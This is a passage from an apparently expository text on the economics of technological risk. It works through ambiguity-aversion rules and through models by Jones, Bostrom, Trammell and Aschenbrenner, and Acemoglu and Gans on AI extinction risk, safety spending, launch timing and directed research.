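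Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, model a planner who discovers how severe further damage will be at some point between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming. An earlier discovery tends to reveal more severe damage. The planner can also pay for research that may produce a fully clean technology. In their published sample paths, research spending falls sharply if the news about damage is good, rises if it is bad, and drops to zero once the clean technology arrives. They acknowledge that scientists dispute whether the climate has tipping points on a global scale.

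### Decision rules for ambiguity

Ambiguity arose in the running example when experts would say only that μ lay between 0.1 and 0.4, so full adoption was worth between 0.6 and −0.6 a period. Suppose 0.1 is an optimistic forecast and 0.4 is a pessimistic one. A planner who gives the optimistic forecast twice the weight of the pessimistic one has an average belief of 0.2 and adopts fully, as before.

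The *maximin* rule ignores the weights and chooses the option with the best worst case, so the planner stays with the safer technology.

*Robust control* lies between the two. The planner imagines an opponent who shifts the weights towards the bad forecast but pays a penalty for moving them far. If w is a forecast's original weight, q its shifted weight and V the value of full adoption under it, the opponent chooses the q's to minimise

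x × Σ qV + ξ × Σ q ln(q/w),

where x is the share of the economy that adopts and the last sum, known as relative entropy, measures how far the weights have moved. The parameter ξ sets the penalty. A high ξ keeps the opponent close to the original weights, and a low one allows almost anything. The opponent's best choice makes each q proportional to w × e^(−xV/ξ), so forecasts that make adoption look worse gain weight. The planner then picks the x that does best against this opponent.

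| Rule | Best share to adopt | Belief in harm the planner would act on at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | 100% | 0.20 |
| Robust control, ξ = 5 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Robust control, ξ = 1 | 58% | 0.29 |
| Robust control, ξ = 0.1 | 6% | 0.40 |
| Maximin | 0% | 0.40 |

Partial adoption is attractive here even though nobody learns anything from it. It limits the planner's loss if the pessimistic forecast is right, so the opponent has less to gain by shifting the weights.

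*Smooth ambiguity aversion* leads to similar choices by a different method. The planner values adoption under each forecast, then averages the results with a formula that counts a bad result for more than an equally large good one. An exponential formula gives exactly the same choices as the penalty on shifted weights. But robust control can also allow for the possibility that every forecast is wrong. Barnett and colleagues use separate penalties for the two kinds of doubt. One applies to shifting the weights on 144 climate models, which start out equal, and the other to errors that all the models might share, including mistaken chances of a research breakthrough or of bad news about damage.

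Their main finding is that more doubt about the odds of a clean-technology breakthrough can lead the planner to spend more on research. Doubt makes any uncertain investment less attractive, but a breakthrough would also end further climate damage, and with it much of the planner's uncertainty. Over a range of moderate aversion to uncertainty, this benefit outweighs the deterrent effect of doubt, and research spending rises. With extreme aversion, the deterrent effect is stronger and spending falls.

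That reversal is one sign of excessive caution, since the planner has become too afraid of failure to pay for a remedy. Implausible shifted probabilities are another, and Barnett and colleagues calculate these probabilities so that readers can judge them. At ξ = 0.1 in the running example, a planner considering full adoption treats the pessimistic forecast as practically certain, although its initial weight was one-third. Few people would defend that belief. Barnett and colleagues report results for several values of ξ and don't choose one for society. A modeller can't just copy one of their values, because ξ is measured in the same units as the value of the outcome, and changing those units changes how cautious the planner is at a given ξ.

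Maximin becomes too cautious whenever someone adds an extreme forecast to the list. Suppose μ = 0.1 has 99% of the weight and μ = 0.3 has 1%. Adoption is worth 0.59 on average, but maximin rejects it because it is worth −0.2 if μ = 0.3. To test for this problem, the modeller can remove the most pessimistic forecast and solve the model again. If the recommendation reverses, it depends on that forecast alone, and the modeller needs a reason for including it. Maximin is easier to defend when all the forecasts are credible and society could not survive the worst case.

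Weitzman suggested that a planner facing an open-ended catastrophe may not need a separate rule for ambiguity, because uncertainty about the spread of outcomes already makes a planner who uses ordinary expected utility extremely cautious. A modeller who gives the planner a fat-tailed belief and then adds ambiguity aversion may therefore be counting the same uncertainty twice.

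## Weighing faster growth against extinction

Weitzman's planner could guard against catastrophe by giving up consumption. Advanced AI poses a different choice, because the technology that might kill everyone might also make people much richer and healthier. In the models below, extinction does finite harm, measured by the value of the lives lost, so the infinite losses of the fat-tailed models do not arise. Their results still range from stopping at once to accepting a 97% chance of extinction.

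### A rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but could end humanity. He assumes that each year of use raises consumption by g = 10% and kills everyone with probability λ = 1% (the paper writes δ for this risk). A planner chooses the number of years of use, T, after which growth and risk both stop and, if humanity survives, consumption stays constant forever. In the model all the growth and risk arrive at once, so T measures how much AI society uses rather than calendar time.

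Let u(c) be the value of living for a year at consumption c, with death worth 0 and today's consumption equal to 1. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−λT) × u(e^(gT)).

One more year of AI raises consumption by gc, which is worth gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit. It also brings an expected loss of λ × u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means when

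v(c) = u(c)/[c × u′(c)] = g/λ.

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, whereas in Weitzman's formula it was the value of a whole life. Population and the discount rate multiply both the gain and the loss, so they cancel, and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over ρ does not affect this rule.

Jones starts from a value of life of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. With g/λ = 10, the planner should use the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature γ. With γ = 1, v and u(c) both equal 6 + ln c, so ln c has to rise to 4. With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v = 7c − 1, so c only has to reach 11/7.

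| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

These figures match the ones Jones reports. With γ = 2, the welfare from a year of life, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, is already 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The planner can therefore gain little from more consumption but would lose all future welfare in an extinction. Using the AI for 4.5 years raises expected welfare by only about 1.4%, compared with 12% for the 40-year plan under γ = 1.

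At λ = 2%, the ratio g/λ falls to 5, below today's v of 6, so the planner should not use the AI at all for any γ in the table. With γ = 1, raising λ from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the time the planner should use the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The starting value of v also matters. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person, which would make v about 4.5. The planner with γ = 1 would then use the AI for 55 years if λ = 1%, with a 42% risk of extinction, or for five years if λ = 2%.

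Jones treats the yearly risk as known, so the planner learns nothing from surviving. Suppose instead that the AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk each year, and that the planner can learn which from experience. The initial risk is still 1% a year, but the probability μ that the planner assigns to the harmful version falls with each safe year. With γ = 1, it falls fast enough that the planner never stops, and so accepts a 50% chance of eventual extinction. With γ = 2, learning only extends the time before the planner stops from 4.5 years to about five.

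### One gamble, and the value of longer lives

In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and if people survive, growth is faster from then on. The planner compares this gamble with never using the AI. The model gives the highest risk the planner would accept, whereas the 33% and 4% above are the risks that build up before the planner chooses to stop. The two kinds of figure are close, so they are easy to confuse.

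In the second model, time preference (net of births) and mortality each reduce the weight on future years by 1% a year. With γ = 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, welfare without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

With 10% growth, the second term shrinks and welfare rises to 342. The planner should take the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. The first row below is a case that Jones does not report.

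| If the gamble succeeds (γ = 2) | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2%, mortality halves | 438 | 26% |
| Growth of 10%, same mortality | 342 | 4.9% |
| Growth of 10%, mortality halves | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption at once, same mortality | 350 | 7.1% |
| Infinite consumption at once, mortality halves | 467 | 30% |

Even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7%, because the welfare from each year of life cannot exceed 7. The welfare from longer lives has no such limit. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years are as valuable as the ones the planner is risking. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives rather than growth.

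With γ just above 1, fast growth alone would justify an extinction risk of up to 35%. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing and treats as a reason to prefer higher values. Anyone using the model to defend a large risk should therefore say whether the expected benefit is greater wealth or better medicine. A γ of 2 removes most of the argument from wealth, and the argument from medicine requires evidence that AI would lengthen lives, which a growth forecast does not provide.

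### What to spend on reducing the risk

The planner may also be able to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much prevention is worth. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing their activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

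American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year, before allowing for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

In the model, society spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, and the extinction risk is then

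0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s).

Jones assumes that the extinction risk is 1% without spending to reduce it. Half of that risk cannot be removed by any amount of spending, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if the planner ignores future generations. It falls to 5.9% if society can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present population. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the best amount averages 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations it is zero, mostly because the risk is low or spending hardly reduces it.

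These figures, from the March 2025 version, fail a simple check. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158%.

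The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The calculation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts only one year of lost consumption, although the plan lasts ten. When all ten are counted, the best amount to spend is zero in every case Jones lists that ignores future generations. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

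Large spending may still be justified, because the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. On these assumptions, a 1% risk justifies large spending only if future people count. If one future generation is counted, the corrected share at a 1% risk is about 5%.

### When faster growth shortens a dangerous period

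Both of Jones's choices in *The A.I. Dilemma* assume that a society without the AI faces no risk of extinction. But if dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops advancing technologically is also at risk. The slides for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) describe a popular claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", which will end in either lasting safety or ruin. The paper examines whether faster technological growth makes ruin more likely.

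The effect of faster growth on extinction risk depends on whether the risk comes from state hazard, which builds up with time, or step hazard, which comes from each advance. (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk.) Suppose technology is dangerous until it becomes eight times as productive as it is now, and the state hazard is 0.5% a year until then. The dangerous period lasts 104 years at 2% growth and 52 years at 4%. Faster growth shortens the exposure but leaves the yearly hazard at 0.5%.

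Step hazard changes the comparison. If the yearly step hazard is proportional to growth, each advance carries the same danger at any speed, so faster growth does not change the total. If it rises more than proportionally, perhaps because hurried developers run more experiments at once and check each one less, faster growth increases the total. The last two columns of the table add a step hazard of 0.2% a year at 2% growth, which rises in proportion to growth in the first of these columns and with the square of growth in the second.

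| Growth | Years in danger | Risk of extinction, state hazard only | With proportional step hazard | With squared step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 208 | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| 2% | 104 | 41% | 52% | 52% |
| 4% | 52 | 23% | 37% | 49% |
| 10% | 21 | 10% | 27% | 68% |

In the last column, the safest growth rate is about 3.2%. More generally, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a finite growth rate can minimise total risk when step hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state hazard. According to the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so the planner faces no trade-off.

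Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that acceleration may also help because richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. The same effect makes Jones's planner stop. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as people spend more on protection, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Goff (2025), summarising the model, notes that acceleration can raise short-term risk and lower civilisation's life expectancy, even though it improves the odds of surviving in the long run.

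Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument concerns acceleration across all sectors. Speeding up AI alone could bring forward a new danger but not the defences against it or the wealth to pay for them. They also say that acceleration can increase the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger.

Another objection comes from an internet forum commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who thinks the argument may fail if the peak of the danger is high enough, as it might be with AI, and would rather spend a larger share of resources on safety than change the speed of growth. A high peak does not refute the argument if society must pass through it anyway, because faster growth still shortens the dangerous period. The height matters more if society can remain at the low-risk stage before the peak, or lower the peak before reaching it.

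Another objection is that growing wealth may not make people safer. *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, criticises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model for tying risk to consumption when new technology is plausibly the greater danger. The later versions, written with Trammell, partly answer this by also considering the time spent at each level of technology. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of falling behind a rival can drive dangerous spending no matter how rich people are.

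### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats ordinary deaths as the danger of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive, a *person-affecting* standard, and leaves the *impersonal* standard, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work.

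His first model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average. If mortality stayed at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Launching lengthens the average remaining life if the probability of extinction, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting also matters a great deal, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

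Much of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97% comes from what each expects AI to do for health. With Bostrom's mortality rates and Jones's other assumptions, including γ = 2, the acceptable risk would be about 72%.

A 97% limit does not mean that people should launch at a 97% risk if they could make the launch safer by waiting. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work cuts the risk by a constant fraction each year, while 2.5% of the population dies. Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The planner should launch once the risk reaches

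(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where m₀ = 1/40 is yearly mortality before the launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 is mortality afterwards and ρ is the discount rate.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches, no discounting | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Same, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
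| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and any wait is nearly useless if progress is very slow. In the slow case, launching at once is the best choice in the undiscounted model, even at a 50% risk of extinction. Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value of distant years, although it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

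Constant mortality of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% mortality and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the planner should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Mortality among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait somewhat, but it is still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

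Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary. He expects it to be moderate until developers have the finished system, very fast for weeks or months once they can study it directly, and slower after that. In his model, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If developers can also run safety tests, the planner should let the results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Bostrom's simulated tests identify terrible systems but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a run of passes is only weak evidence of safety.

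If medicine were about to slow ageing sharply without superintelligence, more people could live through a delay, and the best delay would be longer. Bostrom warns that a real pause could come too early, push work towards less careful developers or become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

A program that searches for the best pause length can return the wrong answer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post by Tom Houlden, extends Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety gains from pausing. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had found a local optimum instead of the global one, and new code did find cases in which a pause was best. A modeller can catch this mistake by comparing welfare at many pause lengths, including zero.

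### Counting people not yet born

The four papers differ as much in what they compare AI with, and in whose lives they count, as in their mathematics.

| Work | Alternative to going ahead | People not yet born | Answer | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | A safe society with no further use of the AI | Included | With γ = 2, 4.5 years of use, or one gamble of up to 4.9% (29% with longer lives) | Curvature; effect on mortality |
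| Jones, *How Much Should We Spend* | AI arrives with less or no safety spending | Excluded, except in one variant | 15.8% of GDP as reported; zero after correcting the units | Size of the risk; effect of spending |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Slower growth in an already dangerous world | Matter through the survival of civilisation | The safest growth rate is usually positive | How speed affects step hazard |
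| Bostrom | Ageing and death at today's rates | Excluded | Up to 97% risk against never launching; delays mostly under ten years | Lives of 1,400 years |

In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom considers only existing people, so his analysis excludes that loss by assumption.

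The best time to launch changes greatly if the planner takes an impersonal view and cares only about whether humanity survives. Suppose other dangers cause extinction at a rate h a year until the launch, a successful launch removes them, and safety work cuts the launch risk at a rate r a year. The chance of survival is then e^(−ht) times the chance that the launch succeeds, and it is highest when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Bostrom attributes the same kind of condition to a 2021 model by Binder. With h at 0.1%, Stern's figure for the yearly chance of human extinction, and a 10% yearly cut in launch risk, the planner should wait until that risk is below 1%. Starting from 20%, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the wait is 79 years, while Bostrom's undiscounted planner would launch immediately.

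During a 79-year wait, most people now alive would die of conditions that superintelligence might have cured. The impersonal planner accepts this because later people would take their place. Someone who gives weight to both the impersonal standard and the interests of people now alive would choose an intermediate date. We cannot determine from evidence about AI how much weight each deserves.

Counting future people can also seem to favour taking more risk. When Jones puts almost as much weight on later years as on the present, the acceptable one-time risk with γ = 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% if mortality does not change, but rises to 91% if AI halves mortality. Part of that rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. The acceptable risk is 50% in his example without this feature, where a fixed number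 of people are born each year and live twice as long, though Jones argues that the feature is unimportant.

Both figures also come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, so refusing the gamble means that every later generation lives a shorter life. If the same medical gains would still be available in 30 years at a much lower risk, people in the far future would lose very little from a refusal today, and a planner who cares mainly about them would wait.

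## Steering research toward the safer technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, technologies improve at fixed rates that nobody can influence. In practice, researchers choose which technology to improve, and a safer one that nobody works on falls further behind each year. Economists use the term *directed technical change* for research whose direction depends on profit and policy.

### Why the leading technology attracts more research

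The standard model comes from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012). In the model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as energy from non-fossil and fossil fuels. Each input requires workers and machines, and each scientist chooses which input's machines to improve. A successful scientist gets a patent for one period, so scientists work wherever a patent pays best. Dirty production damages the environment, which otherwise recovers by itself. But if environmental quality falls to zero, it stays there permanently.

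Let a be the productivity of clean machines relative to dirty ones. The reward for clean research, relative to dirty research, depends on three forces:

- **Productivity.** Improving a good machine by 10% adds more than improving a poor one by 10%. This multiplies the relative reward by a.
- **Price.** The less productive sector's input is more expensive, so improving its machines pays better. This multiplies the reward by 1/a.
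- **Market size.** A better machine earns more if more workers use it. This multiplies the reward by a^n, where n = (1 − α)(ε − 1).

Here α is the share of income spent on machines, which the paper sets at one-third. The *elasticity of substitution*, ε, measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty input that firms use rises by about ε%.

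The productivity and price effects cancel, leaving a relative reward of a^n (ignoring the current period's improvements). If clean machines are half as productive and ε = 3, clean research pays only 40% as much as dirty research. All the scientists therefore work on dirty machines, the productivity gap widens, and clean research pays even less relative to dirty research in the next period.

If ε is above 2.5 and the two technologies are about equally good, research in either sector becomes more profitable as more scientists join it. Scientists might then all choose clean research or all choose dirty research, depending on what each expects the others to do.

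### When a temporary policy is enough

A government can break this cycle by subsidising clean research. In the example, the subsidy has to multiply the profits from clean research by about 2.5. If it only doubled them, clean research would be 79% as profitable as dirty research, and no scientist would switch. Once all scientists work on clean machines, productivity in the clean sector rises by 2% a year. The sector catches up after about 35 years, and the government can then end the subsidy because clean research is more profitable than dirty research even without it.

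Whether this prevents a disaster depends on what happens to dirty production afterwards. Better clean machines draw workers away from the dirty sector, but they also make the economy richer, which raises demand for both inputs. Dirty production stops growing only if the clean input is a good enough replacement, which in the model means ε of at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5.

| ε | Reward for clean research relative to dirty, if clean machines are half as productive | Dirty production in the long run, after a temporary subsidy | What prevents a disaster |
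|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | Rises 1% a year | Ending economic growth |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | Rises 0.4% a year | Permanent policy |
| 3 | 0.40 | Falls 2% a year | Temporary subsidy |
| 10 | 0.016 | Falls 11% a year | Temporary subsidy |

The two lower rows also require that the environment can survive the transition. A subsidy that would have worked if the environment had started out healthy may come too late if it is already close to the threshold.

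Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity of substitution (ε). They use values of 3 and 10 because they expect different kinds of energy to be close substitutes, and their most optimistic result depends on this assumption.

The result also depends on clean technology replacing dirty technology. In another version of the model, research can only make the existing machines pollute less, as a filter does. Subsidies can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent and they slow long-run growth. Research that makes an existing AI system safer resembles the filter, while research on a different kind of AI resembles the clean technology, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

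### Why a tax needs a research subsidy beside it

A high enough tax on the dirty input would also redirect research, because it would enlarge the market for clean machines. With ε = 3 and clean machines half as productive, a tax of about 36% would be enough. But everyone would have to pay it while the clean alternative was still much less productive.

The tax and the subsidy correct different failures. Polluters ignore the damage they do, and a tax equal to that damage corrects this. A research subsidy is the direct remedy when scientists ignore the value of their work to later scientists, which they do because their patents expire. A government with only a tax has to set it higher than pollution alone would justify, so that it also redirects research. In one of the paper's cases, the initial tax has to be 40 times as high without the subsidy.

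A subsidy would be needed even if patents lasted longer than one period, because a permanent patent would still not reward a scientist for all the later inventions that build on the first one.

### What delay costs

Each year without a policy widens the productivity gap that clean research has to close. With ε = 3 and clean machines half as productive as dirty ones, clean research takes about 2.5 years to raise output as much as one year of dirty research would. If the gap widens until clean machines are a quarter as productive, it takes about six years.

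The paper measures the cost of delay as an equivalent percentage cut in consumption in every period. Its simulations define a disaster as 6°C of warming and use Stern's and Nordhaus's values for pure time preference, both with a curvature of γ = 2.

| | ε = 10, Stern | ε = 10, Nordhaus | ε = 3, Stern | ε = 3, Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| Delay of 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
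| Delay of 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |
| No delay, but a tax without a research subsidy | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 3.15% |

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that when ε is high, the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates hardly affects the best policy. At either rate, all research should switch to clean technology immediately. The choice does affect the urgency of switching, because a ten-year delay costs twelve times as much at Stern's rate. With ε = 3 and Nordhaus's rate, the best policy is to wait about 50 years before redirecting research, so a further delay costs very little.

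The paper also describes relying on a tax alone as typically less costly than delay. Its figures support this only at Stern's discount rate. At Nordhaus's rate, relying on a tax alone costs more than a 30-year delay. Anyone citing the model for the high cost of delay should therefore give both ε and ρ.

### Evidence that research follows its own past

Energy prices affect what people invent. In a study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, new air conditioners mostly became cheaper while energy prices were stable, but became more efficient after oil prices rose. David Popp (2002) studied patents from 1970 to 1994 and found, more generally, that energy prices influence the number of energy-saving inventions.

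Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, tested the theory in the car industry. They followed individual firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades, separating "dirty" patents for combustion engines from "clean" ones for technologies such as electric and hybrid cars. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also found path dependence, both from a firm's own earlier patents and from the stock of knowledge around it.

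This supports the model's central mechanism in an industry where clean and dirty cars compete for the same buyers. It is weaker evidence about subsidies, which work differently from the fuel prices the study examines. Firms may also keep developing the same technology for reasons other than accumulated knowledge, such as having managers who have always favoured electric cars. In that case, a temporary subsidy would have a less lasting effect than the model implies. Patent counts also do not measure whether the inventions reduced harm.

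Nuclear power is a well-known case of path dependence. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) recounts that early heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies then developed that design for power stations everywhere except Canada. An early lead is not always permanent, however, since governments did move industry away from CFCs and leaded petrol.

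*Lock-in* is a stronger condition than path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025) uses the term for past choices that make the alternatives effectively unavailable, not just harder to adopt. It notes that a dominant AI design such as the transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, influences industry standards, education and research priorities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate.

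The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for one such mechanism, in which research ideas succeed partly because they suit the chips available at the time. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends this to software, arguing that AI models, tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills now reinforce one another. Both arguments give plausible reasons to expect path dependence in AI, but neither measures how much switching would cost.

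### When nobody knows which path is harmful

The 2012 model assumes that everyone knows which technology is dirty. Gans drops this assumption. His model has two periods and two new technologies, A and B. Each technology suits some sectors better than others, and each is harmful with the same probability μ, independently of the other. As in his model of adoption speed, people discover harm only by using a technology. An alternative may therefore look safe only because nobody has tried it.

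At the start, the two technologies look identical. Scientists divide themselves equally between them, as the planner would want, so early intervention gains nothing. Suppose that only A then advances, every sector uses it, and it turns out to be harmful. Even then, moving research to B is not always the best response.

Suppose each advance adds 1 to a technology's value for the sectors it suits best, and harm subtracts 1.5 however advanced the technology is. After one advance, A is worth −0.5, so the planner stops using it. A second advance would raise its value to 0.5. B would be worth 1 − 1.5μ after its first advance, which is 0.7 if μ = 0.2 but only 0.4 if μ = 0.4. The planner puts more scientists on B if μ = 0.2. If μ = 0.4, the planner puts more on A, which Gans calls "doubling down".

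| Harm | A after a second advance | B after a first advance, μ = 0.2 | B after a first advance, μ = 0.4 | Planner favours A if μ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 44% |

Doubling down on A makes sense only if further progress can outweigh its harm. In the running example, where the damage is 4, A would still be worth −2 after a second advance, so the planner would never use it. The argument also fails if harm grows in proportion to the technology's quality and exceeds its benefit, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume for AI, because more research on A would then make using it worse.

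Gans also compares a ban on researching a harmful technology with a ban on using it. Both lead all scientists to work on the alternative, but the ban on use is better because a research ban still lets people use the harmful technology in its current, immature form.

Taxes equal to expected harm would do better still. They produce the best division of scientists without any research subsidy if the chance of success rises with research effort in a particular way. This result differs from the 2012 model's because Gans's model ends after the second period. No later scientists build on the research, so the main reason for a subsidy is missing.

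Two other simplifications weaken the model's case against early intervention. The technologies start equally advanced, whereas in the 2012 model the clean one starts behind. Gans also lets both scientists and users switch freely after the first period, although he says the reactor case shows how costly switching can become. The model therefore shows that uncertainty about harm alone does not justify steering research early, but it does not test whether the risk of lock-in does.

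### Keeping several AI architectures alive

Developing a second AI architecture, or basic design, provides a fallback, but this helps little if both architectures are likely to cause the same harm. If each has a 20% chance of being harmful and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are harmful is 4%. If the harm comes from what AI can do rather than how it works, both architectures will probably share it, and the chance that both are harmful stays close to 20%. A second architecture might therefore help against a flaw peculiar to transformers, for example, but much less against job losses.

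Too few researchers may work on the fallback technology even when nobody is worried about harm. Suppose nine teams on the leading path have a 60% chance of success, and a tenth would raise it to 62%. The tenth team adds two percentage points to the chance of success, but its tenth of the expected reward is worth as much as a 6.2% chance of the whole reward. It may therefore join the leading path even if its work would be more useful elsewhere. In Gans's model, this incentive can draw too many scientists to the leading path.

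If the fallback technology's harms appear only in use, funding research on it is not enough. Many sectors would also have to adopt it to reveal those harms, because small trials reveal little in Gans's models.

### The risk of backing the wrong path

A government that steers research may misjudge which path is safer. In 1928, a government that wanted safer refrigerants would have subsidised CFCs, which were later found to deplete the ozone layer. The reactor case also counts against steering, because a military programme gave light-water reactors their lead. Stronger lock-in increases both the benefit of steering well and the damage from steering badly.

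Suppose a planner could move everyone from the leading technology to an alternative that brings 0.2 less benefit per period, and either technology would cause damage of 4 if harmful. The move is worthwhile only if the leading technology is at least 0.2/4, or five percentage points, more likely to be harmful. If the planner considers both equally risky, the move reduces benefit by 0.2 per period and avoids no expected damage. Evidence that the leading technology is dangerous therefore does not justify the move unless there is also evidence about the alternative.

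Supporting several technologies reduces the risk of backing the wrong one, but spreading money thinly may achieve nothing. In the 2012 model, a subsidy too small to make clean research the better-paid option moves no scientists into it. In Gans's model, even modest support helps because the first few scientists on a neglected path are very productive. Which model fits depends on how quickly returns fall as more people work on the same technology.

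The case for steering is stronger if users readily switch when the alternative improves or becomes cheaper, because temporary support is then more likely to be enough. It is also stronger if advances on the leading path do not carry over to the alternative, because waiting will then widen the gap between them. For AI, engineers could check whether better chips, data and training methods also improve other architectures. Testing both architectures for the same harm would show whether their risks are separate. If private researchers stay with the alternative after a subsidy ends, the policy has done what the 2012 model predicts. If they leave, the government faces a permanent expense or has backed a technology that cannot compete.

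## Bringing private adoption into line with the social optimum

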